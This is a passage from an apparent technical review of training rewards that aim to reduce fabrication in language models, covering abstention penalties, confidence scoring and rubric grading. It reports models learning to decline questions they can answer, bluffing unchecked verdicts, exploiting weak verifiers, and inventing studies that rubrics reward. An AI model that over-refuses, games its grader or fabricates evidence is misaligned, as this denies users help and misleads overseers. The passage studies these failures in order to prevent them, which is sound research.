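| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1%, 50.8%, 0% | 60.6%, 39.3%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4%, 46.4%, 7% | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 55.7%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10.3%, 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at −0.5 even a model that guesses blindly has no reason to decline, and neither model declined. Between the first row and the last, Qwen changed roughly as the rule predicts, giving about 13 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Granite stopped answering altogether, although it presumably knew some of the answers well enough to clear a 65% threshold.

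On open-ended mathematics, Granite had the opposite problem. It almost never declined before training, so GRPO had no refusals to reinforce, and it still never declined afterwards. Jha and colleagues then trained it to imitate a dataset in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, and then applied reinforcement learning. After this, Granite declined 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 34% to 26%, but its right answers fell much more, from 66% to 35%.

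### How a model stops answering

Gao, Huang and colleagues (*KARL*, 2026) call Granite's kind of failure the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions with the +1/0/−1 reward, and in the run with the smallest batches, the model soon declined every question. When that happens, all the replies in a group get the same reward, so learning stops.

They trace the collapse to groups that contain refusals and wrong answers but no right ones. Early on, most of the groups from which a model could learn about refusing were of this kind, and in such a group a refusal always scores above average. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the size of the gap between the two rewards irrelevant, so one refusal alongside seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the reward for refusing is 0 or −0.9.

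A model that has just failed a question seven times probably should decline it, so these groups are right about their own questions. The harm comes when the model also starts declining questions it can answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in an agent that searches Wikipedia before answering. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, so the agent should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Trained from scratch, it declined 99.9% of the questions. With no reward for refusing, the same agent got 49% right. Refusing takes one step and a successful search takes several, so an agent that cannot yet search well can learn to refuse first. Agents that had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model did not end up refusing almost everything, even when the reward for refusing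 was 0.8.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the KL penalty, which should hold a model near its starting point, fails to stop the collapse. Suppose the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, and $v_0$ is the starting value of $v$. On a question with a chance $p$ of success, training pushes $v$ by an amount proportional to

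$$\sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\Big[(1+c)\,p - c - \beta\,(v-v_0)\Big]$$

Inside the square brackets, $(1+c)p-c$ is the expected gain from answering, and the last term is the penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The factor in front multiplies both, so the reward and the penalty both have less effect as answers become rare. The factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time.

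If every question had its own $v$, the model would still settle close to Chow's rule. Collapse happens only if questions share parameters and answering everything loses points on average. For example, with $c=1$, a model that is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 by answering everything and 0 by answering nothing. Its average reward rises as it stops answering, so the training curve appears to show progress.

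Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. They measured how likely it was to answer 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. In all three runs, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, although the model still got 94–97% of the questions right when forced to answer. When they removed the reward on the hard questions and left the rest unchanged, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their agents for 90 steps.

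The mixture was chosen to make answering every question a losing strategy. The model also declined through a single designated first token, so the results may differ for free-form refusals. The control is still good evidence that hard questions can lead a model to decline easy ones.

Normalisation can also move the threshold. If a group contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, for any value of $c$. When answers are this rare, training favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a developer set $c=3$ to demand 75% confidence, training would still encourage answers at 60%.

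With $c=1$ the threshold is one half, which Che and colleagues give as part of the reason *TruthRL* succeeded. They add that documents or selected questions may have made answering worthwhile there. But Gao and colleagues also used $c=1$ and saw a collapse, so a mild penalty doesn't guarantee success. The grader matters too. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple matching program, the model declined nearly everything and got no question right. A program that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording makes the model look less reliable than it is. If the program accepts only 60% of right answers, a model that is right 80% of the time earns credit 48% of the time, so with $c=1$ the model does better by declining.

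### Adjusting the pay to the question

Several remedies make the reward for declining depend on how well the model does on each question. When a group of responses includes at least one right answer, *KARL* gives right answers +1 and both errors and refusals −1. When a group has no right answers, it gives refusals +1 and errors −1. Gao and colleagues apply the plain key to half the questions in an initial stage so that accuracy can improve first, then use the new reward on all of them. The table shows their results on Natural Questions, the question set they trained on.

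| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right, declined, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right, declined, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7%, 6.0%, 55.3% | 23.0%, 32.5%, 44.5% |
| Plain answer key | 56.3%, 0%, 43.7% | 37.0%, 0%, 63.0% |
| Answer key, +1/0/−1 | 34.9%, 53.6%, 11.5% | 11.9%, 83.0%, 5.1% |
| *KARL* | 42.7%, 40.6%, 16.7% | 26.3%, 49.5%, 24.2% |

*KARL* kept both models answering. With it, Qwen gave 14 more right answers per hundred questions than with the +1/0/−1 reward, but also 19 more wrong ones. If the main concern is fabrication, the simpler reward did better on both models.

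The scoring may explain the extra errors. Suppose the other seven replies in a group all attempt an answer, and each attempt is correct with probability $p$. Declining scores +1 if all seven are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^7$, and −1 otherwise. Its average score before normalisation is therefore $2(1-p)^7-1$, while attempting an answer scores $2p-1$ on average. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.20, so the reward can favour attempting an answer even when nearly four out of five attempts fail.

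The model must still decline some questions at the end of the initial stage. When Gao and colleagues used the plain key on every question in that stage, the model stopped declining and the later stage could not reverse this, for the same reason that Granite never learned to decline mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues instead measure the agent's success rate $\hat p$ on each question beforehand and set the initial reward for refusing to $1-\hat p^{\,\gamma}$. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the reward is 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. Another term lowers the reward when a batch has more refusals than expected and raises it when there are fewer.

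| Pay for refusing, after imitation training | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Adjusted to the question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adjusted reward prevented about as many errors as the fixed reward and lost fewer right answers. It also prevented the collapse in agents trained from scratch. But it requires running the model over the whole training set first.

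*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the +1/0/−1 reward but, after normalising, adds $1-2\hat p$ to the advantage of each refusal, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempts that were right. This favours refusal on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, while leaving the advantages of right and wrong answers unchanged. The adjusted version beat the unadjusted reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is too close to half to establish much.

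### When an unchecked reply competes with a checked one

All of these rewards give credit for "I don't know" without checking whether the model knows the answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the general case, in which one reply earns a guaranteed reward and another earns a larger one only if it passes a check.

Their leading example is a model that must say whether a Python function is correct. It can reply BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also reply CORRECT, which testing can never fully confirm. The reward pays $b$ for CORRECT without a check and $r$ for a counterexample that works. On a buggy function, CORRECT is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $pr$ on average. In any GRPO group that contains both, training should favour the attempt when $pr/b$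 is above 1 and the bluff when it is below 1. (Bottman and Oblomkov leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would move this threshold.)

The comparison is incomplete because the training set also contains correct functions, on which CORRECT is the right reply. The same weights produce the verdict on both kinds of function, so learning to say CORRECT about good code makes the model say it about bad code too. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions exactly when

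$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o\,d}{W_t\,b}$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. $W_o$ measures how undecided the model is about correct functions, and $W_t$ measures the same for buggy ones. On correct functions, $d$ is how much more reward the model gets for the right verdict than for the wrong one, and $s$ is how strongly training on one kind of function carries over to the other. $\kappa$ therefore measures how strongly the correct functions pull the model towards CORRECT, relative to the push from the buggy ones.

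This pull is strong at first and fades once the model's verdicts on correct functions settle. In two code models, $1+\kappa$ started at about 2.1, so a model trained with $pr/b$ between 1 and 2.1 should bluff more at first and recover later. At a ratio of 1.25, one model recognised only 26% of buggy functions after ten steps. Removing the correct functions from training raised this to 92%, but it also left the model calling every correct function buggy by step 30.

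The success rate also changes during training. Below the threshold, bluffs gradually replace attempts, but if the model's attempts improve fast enough, $pr/b$ can rise above 1 before the attempts disappear. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, where the model had to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. As a control, they used a "lottery" that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The lottery gave the same average reward as the checker at the start, but that reward did not increase as the model improved.

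At a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought the ratio to 1.06. All four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs stayed honest and no lottery run did. The lottery isn't a learned judge, but comparing it with the checker isolates an incentive to improve that a reference supplies. A model has no reason to improve its attempts if the grader cannot tell valid ones from invalid ones.

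Raising the reward for the honest verdict too far causes errors on correct functions, because the models carry over what they learned on buggy ones. The measured values predicted this problem above a reward ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called correct functions correct 79% and 78% of the time after training, about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, they did so 45% and 52% of the time. Each model had only one run at each ratio.

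These results suggest starting with a high reward for checked attempts and lowering it once the model has improved enough to keep $pr/b$ above 1 at the lower reward. On the harder puzzles, models trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the beginning fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%. In all three runs where a high initial reward first raised the success rate, the model stayed at least 67% honest after the reward was lowered to the same level.

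Bottman and Oblomkov also ran an abstention task, in which a model either answers a school mathematics problem, which is checked against a key, or says "I don't know", which is not checked. The danger is therefore that the model gives up, not that it bluffs. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems and the reward for a right answer is 1. If the reward for declining is 0.5, then $pr/b$ is 1.4 and the model should keep answering. If the reward for declining is 0.8, the ratio is 0.875, and training will teach the model to say "I don't know" to problems it usually solves, unless its success rate passes 80% in time. The best policy would answer only the problems it has more than an 80% chance of solving, but a collapsed model declines even those.

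The +1/0/−$c$ reward sets up the same comparison between answering and abstaining. Adding $c$ to every reward doesn't change the comparison and gives $r=1+c$ and $b=c$, so the condition $pr/b>1$ is again Chow's rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which started at 70% accuracy, kept answering in one run with $c=3$ ($pr/b=0.94$) and stopped answering in both runs with $c=9$ ($pr/b=0.78$).

Every problem in that task had an answer, so "I don't know" was never correct and $\kappa$ was zero. Adding unanswerable questions, as Shi and colleagues did, would encourage declining. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained an agent from scratch on a set of questions, 30% of which were unanswerable. The agent refused 52% of the test questions, and its share of right answers fell from 47% to 31%.

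### Paying for honest confidence

Another approach removes the choice between answering and declining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model always answer and also state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - \big(q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore gains both by stating its real confidence and by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 70% chance of being right, it earns 0.49 on average by saying 70% and 0.40 by saying 100%. A birthday invented with full confidence costs a point, while the same date offered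 with zero confidence costs nothing, and hardly counts as fabrication because the model does not present it as known.

The reward needs both correctness and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Che and colleagues, who also favour training on confidence, note that the slope of the combined reward is $2p$, so a model that is always wrong and states zero confidence still has no incentive to improve. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score.

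Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: right answers | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
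| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Plain answer key | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain key plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the key-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the other datasets, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. HotpotQA may also be unusually easy for learning calibration, because the model can see whether the relevant paragraphs are there, a clue it lacks when recalling a birthday.

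Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model gives wrong answers if it always answers. A developer can address this after training by hiding every answer whose stated confidence is below $c/(1+c)$, and can change $c$ without retraining. Che and colleagues recommend this because a model that never declines during training cannot collapse into always declining.

Such a filter works better the more reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee that they do. A model that is right 62% of the time and assigns 62% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to hide. On HotpotQA, the model trained on confidence gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A filter strict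 enough to remove most of its errors would also remove many of its right answers.

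## Rubrics and model answers for open-ended questions

The rewards for declining or for stating honest confidence all depend on grading each reply as right or wrong, but many questions have no single right answer. A doctor who asks how to prevent a stroke in an elderly patient with an irregular heartbeat could get several good replies that share few sentences. For such questions, the fixed reference can be a rubric or a model answer that the grader compares with the policy's reply. Neither lists everything a good reply might contain, so the grader can't treat every departure from the reference as an error.

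### Comparing a reply with a model answer

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model answer helps a judge. Eleven open models judged pairs of replies from five datasets in which people had marked the better reply. GPT-4o wrote the model answers. Under the most detailed prompt, the judge had to check the facts in both replies against the model answer, see which reply came closer to it, and discourage content that went beyond it.

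| What the judge had | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No model answer | 73.7% |
| A model answer it wrote itself, brief instructions | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's model answer, brief instructions | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's model answer, detailed instructions | 79.1% |

Replacing the judge's own model answer with GPT-4o's improved results by less than a point when the instructions were brief. The judges needed both a good model answer and directions for using it. Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed at about 86%.

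Shi and colleagues then used such judges in training. They had DeepSeek-V3 write model answers to 60,000 prompts and trained two small models to imitate them. Each small model then wrote five replies per prompt, judged them itself, and trained with DPO on the best and worst. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests in which an LLM judge compares the replies with GPT-4's.

| Reward after imitation training | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
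|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9, 42.2 | 48.8, 56.5 |
| Words shared with the model answer (ROUGE) | 56.4, 52.1 | 50.9, 67.4 |
| Similarity in meaning to the model answer (BERTScore) | 58.8, 53.0 | 55.3, 64.5 |
| Own judgement, no model answer | 67.5, 53.8 | 65.1, 71.8 |
| Own judgement, with the model answer | 73.1, 58.7 | 70.0, 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model with no model answer | 73.9, 58.6 | 66.8, 72.2 |

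A model that judged itself scored 2 to 6 points higher when it could see the model answer, but ArmoRM did as well on Llama without any reference. The scores measure what an LLM judge prefers, and the experiment did not count false claims, so it can't show whether the model answers reduced fabrication. Both models improved substantially in coding and mathematics, where a judge can compare results line by line.

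ROUGE compares words, so it is poor at catching an invented detail. A biography with the wrong birthday shares nearly all its words with one that has the right birthday, and the two would score almost the same. An LLM judge can notice the difference, but only if the model answer is right. The judge's prompt described DeepSeek-V3's answers as factually correct, but DeepSeek-V3 is also the model that gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. If a model answer contains a fabrication, a judge that follows those instructions will favour replies that repeat it.

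### How criteria become a score

Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ in a rubric, negative for something undesirable, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier finds that the reply fits the criterion and 0 otherwise. In these symbols, the formula described earlier from Mahmoud and colleagues is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, instead subtract the weights of the errors a reply makes:

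$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k}$$

For any one rubric, the two formulas rank replies in the same order. Suppose a rubric about a drug has three desirable criteria worth 5 points each (the drug's class, its usual dose and advice about follow-up) and one undesirable criterion worth −5, citing a study that does not exist. A reply that covers all three topics and invents a study scores 0.75 under the formula for $R$ and 0.67 under the formula for $r$. A reply that covers two topics and invents nothing gets the same scores, because the invented study subtracts as many points as one topic adds. If the rubric had omitted the criterion about invented studies, the first reply would score 1 and the second 0.67.

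The facts in a rubric can come from an expert, from documents or from a model's memory. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations. In a method called Rubrics as Rewards, a model derives the criteria for each question from a reference answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench for this method over judges that give a simple rating. Dai and colleagues built a system that retrieves medical passages and writes both the task and the rubric from them, so a criterion can require a particular dose or threshold that the passages support.

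The easiest way to get a rubric is to have a model write one from the question alone. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a rubric checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The policy's reply cannot influence criteria written in advance, just as it cannot influence an answer that a judge commits to first. But both the criteria and the judge's answer are only as good as what the model knew when it wrote them.

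### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated from reference responses. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in one run and gpt-oss-120b in another. In the verifier comparison described earlier, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both. The three stronger models were not used in training.

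Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training verifier | New credit rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend |
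| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in rejected credit under GPT-4o-mini could have happened without the policy learning to exploit its grading mistakes, because such mistakes make up more of any new credit once a policy runs out of real improvements. The reward curves are better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit them. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing almost to the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase in rejected credit.

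Even so, training with the weak verifier improved the medical policy's rubric score overall. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and ended at 27.7%. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, it ended at 31.6%.

The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of replies graded by medical and scientific experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which measures agreement with the experts and weights passes and failures equally. The verifier gpt-oss-120b scored 80, within the panel's range, while GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may therefore have been deserved, although the panel wrongly rejects a criterion only when all three members make an error.

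A language model sorted 53,447 rejected credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 35%, the verifier credited something the reply had left unsaid. In the other 29%, it accepted a related concept or a passage on the right topic instead of the claim the criterion required. A policy that fabricates benefits most from this last mistake, because a wrong figure on the right topic can earn the credit for the correct one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

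Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without paying for a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write replies, and measured how probable the same policy found those replies without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\ell(\text{reply}\mid\text{question}) - \ell(\text{reply}\mid\text{question, rubric})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. As the policy learns to write by itself what the rubric would have prompted it to write, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. Within each run its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and under GPT-4o-mini both peaked partway through training. But the measure tracks how well a policy has absorbed its rubrics, so it can give no warning about errors that the rubrics omit.

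### More complete replies with more errors

Those omitted errors mattered even with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared replies from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model's. They preferred the trained policy's reply on 86% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the original model's reply on 78% without them. The table shows their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

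| Quality | Medical prompts, before and after | HealthBench prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56, 5.63 | 4.60, 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85, 4.00 | 4.78, 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71, 2.80 | 5.42, 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91, 4.82 | 5.82, 5.56 |
| Overall | 4.91, 3.89 | 4.64, 4.41 |

These ratings come from learned judges with no reference, and the biases of such judges are one reason developers wanted rubrics. The familiar bias towards length would have favoured the trained policy, though, since its replies had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The prompt worked against this bias with instructions to count false claims and to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate reply.

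The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, with 5 meaning one or two wrong claims and 3 meaning three or four. A reply nearly three times as long will lose marks on such a scale even if each sentence is as reliable as before, and that seems to be roughly what happened. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted claims from replies to 200 prompts at eight points in training. For a given prompt, replies that met more of the criteria that reward including something tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong did not change (−0.01). Lin and colleagues found much the same after training on preferences.

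The weights in the rubrics suggest why. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts.

| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Mentioning a topic or listing items | 21.2% | 28–35% | 46–58% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
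| Containing no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving out something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Half the weight goes to criteria that spell out a fact, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. These work like an answer key, and the policy learned to state more of the listed facts. The reward did little to discourage errors in the rest of the reply. A prompt had about 26 criteria on average, so avoiding all errors added about as much to the score as stating one listed fact. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" is also all or nothing, so errors after the first don't lower the score further.

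This explanation rests on correlations and on one training run for each combination of field and verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing it by giving more weight to errors, but they did not run that test.

### Criteria that pay for invented evidence

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases in which a rubric seemed to have rewarded the wrong reply. Their policies, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, wrote several replies to each task, and a judge that could not see the rubric ranked those replies. They counted a case when the reply with the highest rubric score fell outside the judge's top group and a reply in that group scored at least 0.15 lower on the rubric. GPT-5.5 then compared both replies with the rubric and assigned each case one cause.

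| Cause | All cases | Medicine | Law and finance | Professional and scientific reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content that no criterion penalised | 33% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| Loosely worded criterion | 29% | 35% | 21% | 21% |
| No failure: the rubric's choice was defensible | 17% | 12% | 24% | 24% |
| Wrong or outdated criterion | 14% | 9% | 14% | 32% |
| Fabricated citations | 6% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
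| Missing credit for necessary content | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

One business report treated the entire market for a product as the company's own revenue and recommended entering at once. It scored 0.68 against 0.32 for the better report because the criteria covered only the market-size arithmetic, so the error went unpenalised. Some criteria rewarded falsehoods directly. One finance rubric contained an outdated tax rate, so a reply that had looked up the current rate lost points.

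The clearest case of a reward for fabrication is a medical task whose rubric required named studies with sample sizes and relapse rates. No such trials existed. A reply that invented them scored 0.69, while an honest reply that said there were none scored 0.14. The judge could not look up the studies, so it could check that the reply contained names and numbers, but not that they were real. Whenever a criterion requires evidence and the grader checks only its form, a policy that has no evidence to cite can earn the credit only by inventing some.

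Training would strongly reinforce inventing studies. Suppose one of eight replies contains invented studies and scores 0.69, while the seven honest replies score 0.14 each. The variant of GRPO that Dai and colleagues used doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the reply with invented studies would get an advantage of +0.48 and each honest reply would get −0.07.

The 6% is a share of disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how often the policies fabricated. It also leaves out some fabrications, because the category for unpenalised wrong content includes other kinds of made-up claims. Medicine probably had the most fabricated citations because its research tasks are likely to have criteria about studies.

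Giving the rubric writer the evidence does not fully solve the problem. Qin and colleagues wrote 169 tasks that each require a conclusion the accompanying documents cannot support. In one, the user wants a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as though the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. A reply that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest reply that explained why no figure was possible scored 36.

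Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks, without any hint that the tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote a reply designed to score well. On 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, this reply made a claim that the documents did not support and still scored at least as high as the honest reply. These figures depend heavily on which model decides what the documents support. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping one set of rubrics, replies and scores fixed, the rate on 45 hard tasks went from 33% to 76%. They also did not train a policy. Unlike Opus 5 here, a policy in training never reads its rubric, although it can learn by trial and error what the rubric rewards.

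### Attempts to repair rubrics

Dai and colleagues test whether each rubric can be exploited before training on it. A model that can see the rubric writes a reply that is as useless as possible but still scores well, and the same model answers the question honestly without seeing the rubric. If the honest reply doesn't outscore the exploiting one by at least 0.20, the model rewrites the task and the rubric. During training, the system also adds criteria when the rubric scores disagree with those of a judge that can't see the rubric. It keeps a new penalty only if it applies to the exploiting reply and not the honest one, and a new reward only if the reverse is true.

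In one task about stroke prevention, the original rubric missed two errors: miscounting an 82-year-old's points on a stroke-risk scale, and recommending a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the information needed to justify it. After the rubric repair, the average reward for the policy's replies fell from 0.94 to 0.48. Across the tasks rewritten before training, the useless reply's average lead over the honest one fell from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest reply scored higher on 33% of these tasks after the repair, up from 0.1%.

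This attack is poorly suited to finding rubrics that reward fabrication, because the instructions forbid the attacking model to invent anything. A rubric that rewards made-up studies can pass the attack and go into training, where the policy may discover that inventing studies is rewarded. The rewriting instructions could make this worse, because they single out questions whose correct answer is a plain negative, such as "no such threshold exists", and ask for a version that requires specifics. That stops a policy from earning easy credit, but it also removes questions on which the honest reply is that the evidence does not exist. In the medical runs, fabricated citations made up 9% of the disputed cases in the first half of training and 11% in the second.

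Repairs added during training also did less to penalise errors than one might expect. Missing penalties were the most common cause of failure, but about four fifths of the new criteria in the 9-billion-parameter run rewarded correct content. A reward for the right dose encourages the policy to state it, but doesn't discourage the policy from inventing a study two sentences later.

Yang and colleagues let their attacking model write any reply that meets the whole rubric but has a serious defect, such as a false statement like the one about Paris. A separate judge must confirm the defect before the rubric changes. On questions that test knowledge, the share of pairs in which the rubric scored the better reply higher rose from 62% to 74%. But the judge has no reference, so this method can probably add penalties only for falsehoods the judge recognises.

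Qin and colleagues tried two other repairs. They instructed the rubric's author to reward answers that handle the evidence faithfully, and separately built rubrics from a list of the claims that an answer may and may not make, given the documents. The table gives the main results for all these repairs.

| Repair | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and rewrite (Dai and colleagues) | Score on HealthBench Professional | 50.6 | 53.3 |
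| Attack and rewrite (Yang and colleagues) | Better reply scored higher, nine test sets | 70.1% | 77.1% |
| Instruction to reward faithfulness, Claude Opus 5 | Rubrics exploited, 45 hard tasks | 36% | 22% |
| Instruction to reward faithfulness, GPT-5.6-sol | Rubrics exploited, 45 hard tasks | 42% | 36% |
| Instruction to reward faithfulness, Claude Sonnet 5 | Rubrics exploited, 45 hard tasks | 67% | 49% |
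| List of permitted and prohibited claims | Rubrics exploited, 45 hard tasks | n/a | 0% |

The instruction helped somewhat, but with only 45 tasks, Sonnet's change was the only one clearly distinguishable from chance. The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the list used in the rubric was also used to judge whether a reply counted as an exploit. The result does show that a verifier can apply such a list once someone has written it. None of these experiments measured how often a trained policy invents facts.

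To address fabricated citations, Dai and colleagues recommend naming the expected sources in the criterion, letting the grader search for the cited studies, and giving credit when a response says that no evidence exists, but they tested none of these. Naming the sources would turn the criterion into an answer key, which works only if whoever writes the rubric knows the literature. Searching would catch studies that don't exist, within the limits already described for citation lookups.

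In the example of the missing trials, a large enough credit for reporting that no evidence exists would have reversed the result. But a policy could earn that credit on other questions by saying "no trials exist" without looking. Unless the grader searches for trials in those cases too, that reply is guaranteed a reward without being checked, like the verdict CORRECT in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with Python functions.

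## When the reference is silent or the verifier is wrong

The rubric that required trials nobody had run was a false reference, so even a perfect grader applying it would have rewarded fabrication. References can also fail to cover a claim or be out of date, and a verifier can misapply a sound reference. Researchers in automatic summarisation encountered faulty references years before developers trained language models on checkable rewards.

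### Reference summaries that added facts

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary was a journalist's introductory sentence to the article, so it often contained background that the rest of the article did not repeat. Three annotators compared 500 of these summaries with their articles. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article.

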